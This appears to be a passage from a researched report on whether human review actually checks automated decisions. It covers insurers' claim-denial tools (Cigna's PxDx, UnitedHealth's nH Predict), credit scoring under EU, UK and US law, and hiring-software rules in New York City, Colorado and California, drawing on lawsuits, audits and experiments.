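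Much of this is consistent with the reporting. If the other 6% of checked claims ended in denial, 300,000 denials would imply about 5 million checked claims, which is plausible for an insurer with 18 million members. The batches of 50 match the former doctor's description. Whether PxDx counts as AI doesn't affect whether a doctor read the claim. The accounts differ mainly on how doctors reviewed the claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side set out its case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, but it doesn't mention the patient's medical records.

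Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. The first substantial ruling was the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna had argued that its doctors still made the decisions. The judge replied that a plan's promise of a decision by a medical director can't mean that an algorithm decides "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

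At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so this ruling is not a finding that Cigna's doctors worked that way. The judge accepted Cigna's uncontradicted evidence that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. He also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that required Cigna to cover their care. The rest of the lawsuit is about whether a doctor made the decision, and the plaintiffs could win without proving that any denial was medically wrong.

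By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked for a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs' request to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied this way. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

### UnitedHealth: a prediction and a target

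UnitedHealth's disputed tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility. It compares the patient with a database of about six million others, according to Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026). The lead plaintiff in the case against UnitedHealth is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

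The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of medical professionals to override patients' own doctors. According to the law firm AGG's summary of the complaint, they also allege that the company knew the tool had a 90% error rate and counted on only about 0.2% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

Potter describes internal documents, first reported by the medical news site STAT, that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If managers applied it to averages, a coordinator could give one patient extra days, but only by shortening another's stay. A reviewer in that position might read every file carefully and still have almost no power to act on what they found.

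The court has not decided whether any of this broke the law. It dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs argue breach of contract, since UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. As in the Cigna case, the insurer's promise of human review has helped patients in court.

In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company rewarded and disciplined the staff who recommended care (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The order excludes the tool's source code and data. The documents could show how often staff departed from a prediction and what happened to them afterward.

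The same order cites an October 2024 report by the Democratic staff of a US Senate subcommittee. The report found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care, which patients receive after leaving hospital, more than doubled after the insurer began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the subsidiary that built it. The rate rose from 10.9% of prior authorisation requests in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022.

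That increase is an official finding, but it doesn't establish that nH Predict caused it or that the extra denials were wrong. Many insurers relaxed prior authorisation in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the starting point may be unusually low. The Senate's figures also cover rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, not just nursing facilities. UnitedHealth gave the court evidence that it doesn't use nH Predict in either type of hospital, and the plaintiffs produced nothing to contradict it.

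The case is still far from trial. On 1 September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth add a new defence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The plaintiffs say in the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for insurance that lacked the promised review. UnitedHealth wants to argue in response that courts can't award damages that would in effect rewrite prices filed with a regulator. In May the court expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, but that date may slip because the judge asked both sides in September to propose new deadlines.

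### What appeals can and cannot measure

The alleged 90% error rate is the share of denials that were reversed among those that patients appealed. Other figures on appeals look just as bad for insurers:

| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2023 (3.2 million denials) | about 12% | over 80% |
| Private insurers' claims in federal data, 2021 (over 49 million denials) | about 0.2% | not given |
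| nH Predict, as the plaintiffs allege | about 0.2% | about 90% |
| Cigna's PxDx, by the company's own estimate | 5% | not given |

The Medicare Advantage figures come from KFF, a health policy research organisation, as cited by Potter. PBS News Hour reported the federal data, and ProPublica found the Cigna estimate in a company document. The plaintiffs' 0.2% appeal rate may be too low for UnitedHealth's patients, because it matches the federal figure for a different kind of insurance and Medicare Advantage members appeal far more often.

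When plans reverse four in five of the denials that patients appeal, it suggests that the first decision is often poor, but it is very weak evidence about the denials that nobody appealed. Suppose a plan denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 120 and the plan reverses 96. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if the 880 that nobody appealed were all correct, to about 98%, if they were all wrong. On the plaintiffs' figures for nH Predict, appeals reversed fewer than two in every thousand denials, so the share could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 100%.

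The true error rate is probably well below the reversal rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case and a doctor willing to help. But it might not be, because some of the patients with the best grounds for an appeal are too ill to make one, and others find it easier to pay. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the company knew many patients would pay a bill of a few hundred dollars rather than appeal.

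A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. The patient's doctor may have sent a missing test result with the appeal, in which case the denial was reasonable given the information available at the time. A failed appeal doesn't prove that the denial was right, either. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. If van Terheyden had stopped after the first appeal, as most people presumably would, his case would have appeared in the statistics as a correct denial.

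An audit of randomly chosen denials avoids most of these problems. HHS's inspector general published one in 2022, covering a week of denials in June 2019 by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Its reviewers concluded that 13% of the denied prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules, as did 18% of the denied payment claims. If 13% still applied in 2023, plans would have wrongly refused about 416,000 requests that year. That is a serious failure, but the error rate is far below the 80% or 90% that the appeal figures seem to suggest.

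The audit looked at denials that insurers had issued after whatever review their doctors gave them. It therefore measures how many of those denials were wrong, but not how often the software was wrong or how many of its mistakes the doctors caught. The inspector general traced many of the wrongly refused payments to people overlooking a document during manual review, and others to badly programmed systems. Calculating a catch rate would require data on cases in which software proposed a denial and a doctor approved the care instead. ProPublica could not establish how many such cases PxDx produced, and insurers do not usually publish the number. Even that would give only an override rate, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

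### Have the newer laws made a difference?

No published study appears to compare denial rates, review times or reversals before and after SB 1120, the laws modelled on it or the 2024 Medicare Advantage rule took effect. The lawsuits can't show the effects of these rules either, because the conduct they describe mostly came earlier.

The available totals are too crude to show whether a doctor's review changes denials. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) reports that insurers denied about a quarter of all claims in California in 2024. Totals like this include refusals for reasons such as missing paperwork, which no doctor has to review, so SB 1120 could halve the number of wrong medical denials and barely change the overall figure.

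The new law may have only a small effect. California already required a doctor to decide on denials when Cigna's doctors were signing them 50 at a time, and the new law relies on the same kind of reviewer, still employed by the insurer. Because the new law requires reviewers to consider the patient's history, a denial signed without opening the file is harder to defend. But that matters only if regulators or courts examine how long doctors spent and what they opened. Cigna, at least, was able to track this, and its medical directors received a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared.

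If someone did enforce a real review, the main effect might be to raise insurers' costs. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. A later ProPublica article, republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, reports that Cigna listed four minutes for a doctor to handle one prior authorisation request. Some of Cigna's medical directors complained that this was too short to do a good job. At four minutes each, the same denials would take 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full-time over those two months.

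Many of these denials would not have been worth making if each had needed a conventional review. Former executives told ProPublica that a conventional denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay small claims without looking at them. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, which is probably less than a conventional review would have cost.

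An enforced mandate might therefore protect patients even if the doctors caught few errors, because the insurer would go back to paying small claims. It would also pay for some tests that patients didn't need. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the team that built PxDx, defends the system by arguing that reviewing every rejection by hand would add administrative expense and that everyone benefits when insurers refuse unneeded care. How much patients would gain overall depends on how many small claims were wrongly denied, which neither Cigna nor its critics have shown.

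## What does human review add to automated credit decisions?

A bank that wrongly refuses a loan loses the interest it would have earned, so it has more reason than a health insurer to avoid wrong refusals. But it rarely learns which refusals were wrong, because its records show the losses from borrowers who stopped paying but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

The machine output is usually a credit score, a number that estimates how likely a person is to repay. A credit bureau or the bank's own software calculates it from records such as past loans and missed payments, on the assumption that people with similar records will behave similarly. Suppose a bank lends only to people who score at least 580, and a woman applying for an €8,000 car loan scores 540. The bank's website can refuse her in seconds, before any employee sees her application. A loan officer who then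 finds that the missed payment behind her low score belongs to someone else with the same name can override the machine and grant the loan. Officers can also override it by refusing people who meet the minimum score.

A reviewer who looks only at refusals can approve reliable borrowers who were wrongly turned away, but can also approve people who won't repay. The experiments on lending mostly measure unpaid loans, while the laws on review mainly protect refused applicants.

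### When is a refusal "solely automated"?

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a credit refusal if the refusal is a decision, is based solely on automated processing, and has legal or similarly significant effects on the applicant. The regulation's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender can avoid the article by involving a person in the decision, and the cheapest way to do that is to have an employee confirm whatever the software proposes.

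European data protection authorities tried to rule this out in their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), which require oversight to be more than a "token gesture" and to come from someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision". That person should also consider all the relevant data. An employee who checks identity documents but can't approve anyone below the cut-off fails that standard, however carefully she works. A manager who can approve anyone but doesn't understand what the score measures also fails it.

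The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company to send her its data on her and to delete entries she believed were false. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

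The EU's highest court, the CJEU, rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is insufficient. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and banks generally don't know how a score came about.

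The judges also described Article 22 as a "prohibition in principle", which applies whether or not the borrower invokes it. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the article's exceptions applies. Lawyers had disagreed over two readings of the article, and the judges' description favours the stricter one.

After this ruling, a bank can no longer avoid Article 22 by using a loan officer who always follows the score. But the CJEU set no percentage for "strongly". Evidence on how often banks depart from a score also has the same weakness as an override rate, because a bank could look less dependent on the score by letting its officers contradict it more often, even if they were usually wrong.

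The ruling also exposes a practical difficulty in reviewing a score, because the power to grant the loan and the information behind the score belong to different companies. Under the authorities' guidelines, one reviewer should have both. An employee of the credit bureau can delete a false entry and recalculate the score, but the decision to grant the loan rests with a loan officer, who usually can't see why the score is low.

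### The right to ask for a person

Article 18 of the EU's newer Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), gives borrowers a broader right, which applies whenever the assessment of a borrower "involves" automated processing of personal data. A borrower can therefore use it even if a loan officer looked at her score and thought hard before refusing her. She can obtain a clear explanation, give her own point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell her about this right and, if it refuses her, explain how to contest the decision.

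Article 18 doesn't say how qualified the reviewer must be, how long the review may take, or whether the officer who refused the loan may also review it. It does limit leniency, because a lender may grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations of the loan. Article 18 doesn't cover mortgage loans, usually the largest a household takes out, but Article 22 does.

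EU states had to adopt national rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). Some states kept to the 2026 date. The day before it, the Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a press release from Austria's retail association, announced the start of the new Austrian law. Croatia also scheduled its law for 20 November, according to Poslovni dnevnik's *Od 20. studenog na snazi će biti novi zakon o potrošačkom kreditiranju*.

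Many other states were late to adopt the directive. At the beginning of October 2026 the European Commission gave Portugal and 15 others two months to do so, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros* (2026). Spain was one of them, and Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026) reported that the new guarantees for borrowers were not yet in force there. It isn't yet clear how many of the sixteen met the deadline, which passed at the start of December. Because a directive binds governments, a borrower generally can't enforce it against a private bank until the state passes its own law, whereas the GDPR applies directly.

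The UK has moved away from the EU's approach. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the British version of Article 22 and generally allows significant automated decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The change may make little difference to loans, because an EU lender can already automate a refusal under the contract exception if it offers review afterwards.

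American law relies on telling applicants why they were refused credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days, that gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles the applicant to a free copy and lets her dispute mistakes in it. Neither law entitles her to have a person reconsider the refusal.

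Review that tells applicants why they were refused can correct some errors, because applicants can do part of the checking. Unlike a patient with a mistranslated discharge sheet, a borrower who is told she was refused over a missed payment knows whether she missed one. She may well catch a mistaken record that no loan officer would question. She is much less able to tell whether the model gave too much weight to a correct record.

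### How often do borrowers ask?

No European regulator appears to publish how often borrowers request human review or how often it changes the result. Article 18 requires lenders to document their assessments, but it doesn't require them to report requests or outcomes.

An invented example shows why both numbers matter. A bank automatically refuses 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 would have repaid. Only 100 ask for a review, and 50 of those would have repaid. The reviewer approves 30 of these 50, along with 5 people who later default. The reviewer's catch rate is 60%, and the bank could report that it reversed 35% of contested refusals, but review has corrected only 30 of the 2,000 mistakes, or 1.5%.

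Even the bank would not know most of these figures, because it can find out only whether the 35 new borrowers repay. It can't learn that 20 of the 65 people it refused again would have repaid too. To measure its catch rate, it would have to lend to a random sample of the people it normally refuses and accept the losses.

### When lenders can adjust the model

The clearest experimental evidence that people can improve on a credit model comes from companies that sell goods to other companies on credit. A supplier that delivers timber today and expects payment next month is making a loan, so it has to decide how much each customer may owe. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 such lenders with close to 500,000 customers in total. All the lenders subscribed to Credit2B, a service that scores firms with a neural network and recommends a credit limit for each.

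At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. The instructions told them to use it if they had expertise or private information about a customer. The other half, the control group, continued to see a fixed number. The actual loans made by lenders with the slider departed from the recommendations by about 18% more than those made by the control group.

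Over the following two months, the share of credit that customers failed to pay on time fell by 13% more for lenders with the slider than for those without it. The risk that a debt would go to a collection agency also fell further. Costello and colleagues traced the improvement mainly to private firms with no social media accounts, for which the model had little data. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms with social media accounts.

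The lenders made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores. The improvement in payments therefore suggests they had found some firms the model underrated. This makes the experiment unusually relevant to people whom a machine wrongly refuses. Comments in the suppliers' files give an idea of what they knew. One customer promised to pay because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms from the get-go".

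Discretion made payment worse where several suppliers competed for the same customer. The lenders with the slider also saw a much larger rise in total orders, so they may have accepted slower payment in return for sales. That can be a reasonable trade, but a person who overrides a risk score may then be trying to win sales rather than correct the score.

Lenders in both groups could already depart from the machine's recommendations, and their loans differed from these by 62% on average, so the experiment did not compare a machine alone with a machine plus a person. Two months is also a short time to judge credit decisions. Costello sat on an advisory board for Credit2B, though random assignment makes it less likely that this connection affected the result.

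### When the machine replaces the underwriter

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found the opposite for car loans. It studied a large American lender that buys loans from car dealers. From 2013, the lender randomly sent about half of its applications to human underwriters and half to software that did all the underwriting. About 2 million applications led to roughly 140,000 loans.

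The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit than people's and had a 6.8% lower default rate, at about 21.9% compared with 23.5%, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. The machine also charged 0.44 percentage points more interest, so borrowers paid for part of the lender's gain. People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the machine did better on risky and complicated ones.

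The lender that Jansen and colleagues studied restricted high-risk borrowers' access to loans of more than 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters approved a conspicuous number of loans just below that limit, often to borrowers with a past bankruptcy, and charged them less than the machine would have. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the limit was 8 percentage points lower for the machine's loans than for the underwriters'.

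The underwriters' pay may explain this. The dealer offers each loan to several lenders and picks the best bid, so a low interest rate helps an underwriter win the business. An earlier draft, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), mentions that the underwriters earned a monthly commission. An underwriter whose income depends on winning loans has a reason to offer a low rate to a risky borrower who barely meets the rule, and the company bears the loss if the borrower defaults. The pattern at 125% fits that explanation, but the researchers did not test it by varying pay.

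None of these underwriters reviewed the machine's decisions. The software did better than they did working without it, but people who do worse than a machine on their own may still improve decisions when working with it. The experiment can't show whether the underwriters or the software made more wrongful refusals, because the data contain no rejected applications.

### Knowledge, limits and pay

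| | Suppliers with the slider | Car loan underwriters |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | More discretion over a model against less | People alone against the machine alone |
| Information the model lacked | Often considerable, from dealing with the customer | Little, apart from what a dealer sometimes passed on |
| Size of change allowed | A bounded range around the model's credit limit | The whole decision, within company guidelines |
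| Incentive | More sales, though staff pay was not observed | Monthly commission and pressure to win the loan |
| Result | Late payment fell 13% more | The machine's default rate was 6.8% lower than the underwriters' |

The two experiments also differ in what made a loan difficult. A car buyer with a bankruptcy, a low credit score and large debts is a complicated case, but the file contains plenty of numbers, and software combines numbers better than a person does. A small private firm with no published accounts is hard to judge because the model has little data, while a supplier who talks to the firm every week may know a good deal about it.

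In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern within one company, a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. According to the study's slides, the company relied on loan officers until 2020, then on AI alone, and from mid-2023 on officers who received AI recommendations. The officers added more profit to the AI's recommendations when they used "soft" information, the kind that doesn't fit into a database, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. The comparison was not randomised, but it makes it less likely that the contrast between suppliers and car lenders is due only to differences between the industries.

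A bank employee who reviews a stranger's online application is closer to the car loan underwriter than to the timber supplier. The Consumer Credit Directive could narrow that gap, because it allows the borrower to give her point of view. She can tell the reviewer that she started a better-paid job last month or that a listed debt is in dispute. Some applicants will exaggerate, so the reviewer needs time and authority to ask for a payslip. A review that only reruns the same data through the same model can't use this information.

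Managers' instructions to loan officers may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically.

### Risk scores in the hands of lay people

Green concludes that the vast majority of research, including his own work with Yiling Chen, finds people unable to perform the oversight that laws expect of them. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked online workers to predict outcomes, including whether borrowers would repay, with the help of a risk score. Under most conditions, the participants could not judge how accurate the score or their own predictions were. They also did not adjust their reliance on the score according to how well it performed,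 which a reviewer must do to catch errors without changing correct decisions.

Their later experiment, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), had 2,140 participants and covered decisions as well as predictions. In the part about government loans, seeing a risk score made participants more cautious about risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. That caution might suit a commercial bank, but it could defeat the purpose of a public programme meant to help people who struggle to borrow elsewhere, even if each prediction became more accurate.

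The participants had no training in lending, no knowledge of the applicants and no career at stake, so the results apply more to untrained reviewers than to experienced loan officers. The participants in a European Commission experiment on lending and hiring were professionals.

### Discretion and race in mortgages

One argument for human review is that a person can notice when a model treats a group unfairly, but loan officers can also discriminate. American mortgages offer a way to compare loan officers with models, because lenders commonly run an application through an automated underwriting system that doesn't use the applicant's race and then make the final decision themselves.

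*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2022) compared automated recommendations with lenders' decisions. Black and Hispanic applicants were less likely to receive automated approval, largely because they had lower credit scores and borrowed more relative to their means. Measured risk explained most of the gap in refusals. Risk factors missing from the data explained at least part of the remaining one to two percentage points. On this evidence, lenders' discretion adds little to the disparity in refusals and doesn't remove the much larger disparity caused by unequal finances.

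Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, estimated that Black and Hispanic borrowers pay over $450 million a year more in interest than equally risky white borrowers. Online lenders had smaller gaps for some government-insured mortgages but similar gaps for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies. Replacing face-to-face meetings with software therefore did not reliably eliminate the difference in interest rates.

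Khoei cites Howell and colleagues (2024) for the finding that automation reduces discrimination in credit decisions. They studied the Paycheck Protection Program, a pandemic program in which the US government bore the credit risk and private lenders chose which firms to serve. Banks lent more to Black-owned firms after automating their procedures. Caution about risk probably doesn't explain their earlier reluctance, since a default would have cost them nothing. But automation also made small loans cheaper to process, so less bias explains only part of the increase.

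## Does human review correct biased or mistaken hiring software?

Employers, like banks, learn how a decision turned out only when they accept the person. If software wrongly rejects an applicant and a recruiter doesn't correct the mistake, the employer's records will show nothing unusual.

Employers use screening software between the application and the interview. It predicts how well each applicant would do the job from details such as education, experience or test answers. Some programs turn the prediction into a score and show the recruiter a list of applicants ranked by score. Others decide automatically who moves forward, so the recruiter may see only the applicants who got through.

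Suppose 400 people apply for a job and 60 of them would do it well. The software ranks all 400, and the recruiter has time to read only the top 40 applications, which include 25 of the good applicants. Even if she judges those 40 perfectly, her review can't correct the software's rejection of the other 35 good applicants, because nobody reads their applications.

### New York City's Local Law 144

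New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and began enforcing the requirement in July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). The law doesn't require anyone to review the tool's output, nor does it require the employer to act if the audit finds a disparity.

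The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Here the ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, but a low ratio alone doesn't determine whether the employer broke the law.

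*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) points out that Local Law 144 does not require an employer to offer candidates an alternative to automated screening unless another law requires one, for instance for a disabled applicant. Yet lawyers sometimes describe the law as letting candidates avoid automated screening. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) refers to a right to "opt out" by requesting an alternative process.

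A human decision-maker's role can also determine whether the law applies. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's rules, a tool meets that definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

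Two employers could therefore buy the same program and have different duties. An employer that interviews everybody who scores above 80 needs an audit, but one that tells its recruiters to give the score and work experience equal weight doesn't. Those recruiters might in practice never interview anyone below 80. The law would then apply, but an outsider would have to find that out. As in Québec, an organisation has fewer duties if a person takes part in the decision, and in New York the employer judges how large that part is.

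### Who complies with the New York law?

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to half an hour each. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mainly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent employers of shop or warehouse staff.

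These figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that theirs falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others were required to. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some employers had posted statements that they didn't rely solely on automated tools. That alone doesn't exempt them, because the law also covers tools whose score outweighs every other criterion.

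A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits published by November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, while an industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to manage job applications. The gap probably overstates non-compliance because some of that software only stores and sorts files.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from published audits were below 0.8, but employers may be publishing mainly the good results. Auditors told another research team that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding a bad audit could be rational, since the fines for not publishing come to at most about $547,500 a year, while the audit could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. Gerchick and colleagues also show that many tools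 could fall below 0.8 once applicants whose race or sex is missing from the data are counted.

Even a complete and honest audit would not show whether human review works, because it measures only the tool. If the software advances men and women at the same rate and the recruiter then interviews mostly men, the impact ratio is still 1. The ratio also doesn't change if the recruiter notices that the software has undervalued women and corrects for it.

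The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its law on hiring tools, from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective" in December 2025. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. In one call, the hotline told the caller, who was posing as a victim, to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

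The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, on matters such as auditor independence and data quality. Neither check covered the much larger group of employers that had published nothing.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it mostly waited for complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and another in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. Timko and Schmidt report that the city declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

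The head of the department had made a similar case to the city council in June 2025, saying that her agency was not an expert in AI, had received no new resources for the law and had not received a significant number of complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). A low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance if most callers can't reach the agency. Rejected applicants also rarely know whether software scored them, let alone how much weight the score had.

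### Colorado and California

A 2024 Colorado law would have let people appeal certain automated decisions to a human. The state postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*, then replaced the whole law on 14 May 2026, before anyone could use that right. The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, but a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

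The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), keeps a right to human review. A job applicant rejected in a decision that software materially influenced can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration". The same right covers lending, insurance, health care and other fields. But an employer has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase that the law's list of definitions doesn't explain. A company that rejected 5,000 people for ten posts might argue that it can't reasonably reconsider them all.

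The law sets unusually specific requirements for reviewers. A reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, training in the task, and enough information to understand the tool's limitations and the main factors behind its output. She must also consider the available primary evidence and "not default to the system output". A recruiter who confirmed a rejection after rereading only the score would fail this test, but she might pass if she read the application itself. The law does not require reviewers to correct a minimum share of mistakes.

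Colorado's law requires employers to keep compliance records for three years, which Section 1557 doesn't require for reviews of translations. However, only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's law. Until 2030, the attorney general must give an employer 60 days to fix a fixable violation before going to court, according to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

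Colorado's law can apply to an employer that uses hiring software even if a recruiter makes the final decision. It applies if the software's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the result, for example by ranking the applicants. The state's draft rules of October 2026 would make this easier to prove by presuming that software influenced a decision if the output concerned the applicant, the decision-maker looked at it, and the decision matched it. The employer could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information.

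Crenshaw (2026) wrote *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. He argues that the presumption in Colorado's draft mistakes correlation for causation, because it also applies to a trained recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software. He is right that agreement proves little, for the same reason that a low override rate proves little. But in New York, which has no such presumption, outsiders can't check employers' descriptions of their own process. Colorado's draft would place the burden of proof on the employer, which has the records.

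Crenshaw also says that the law requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. This omits two other duties in the law, to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output, which would do the most to prevent rubber-stamping. Consumer groups, including the privacy advocacy group EPIC, have asked the state to strengthen the rules.

California's regulations on automated decisions, made under its consumer privacy law, also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only if a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This standard resembles the European authorities' reading of Article 22.

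Where California's rules apply, a business must let people opt out of the automated system or appeal to a person who can overturn its decision. An employer need not offer either if it uses the tool solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. It could then reject an applicant without any human review.

| | New York City | Colorado | California |
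|---|---|---|---|
| When a tool is covered | Its output is the only or weightiest criterion, or overrules other conclusions | Its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result | The employer uses its output without human involvement |
| Effect of a real human decision | May take the tool outside the law | No automatic exemption | Takes the tool outside the rules |
| Human review of a rejection | Not required | On request, if commercially reasonable | Appeal or opt-out, but not for many hiring tools |

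### When the software is biased

A right to meaningful review helps an applicant only if the reviewer notices what the software got wrong. Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested this with people who screened job applicants. Without AI, participants chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When an AI system favoured one group, they chose its preferred candidates up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on bias in language models.

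Participants showed no racial preference without AI, so the shift must have come mainly from the recommendations. The 90% is the highest figure, not the average, so it doesn't mean reviewers generally accept nine in ten biased recommendations. Still, the result shows that people who seem to treat groups equally can follow biased recommendations.

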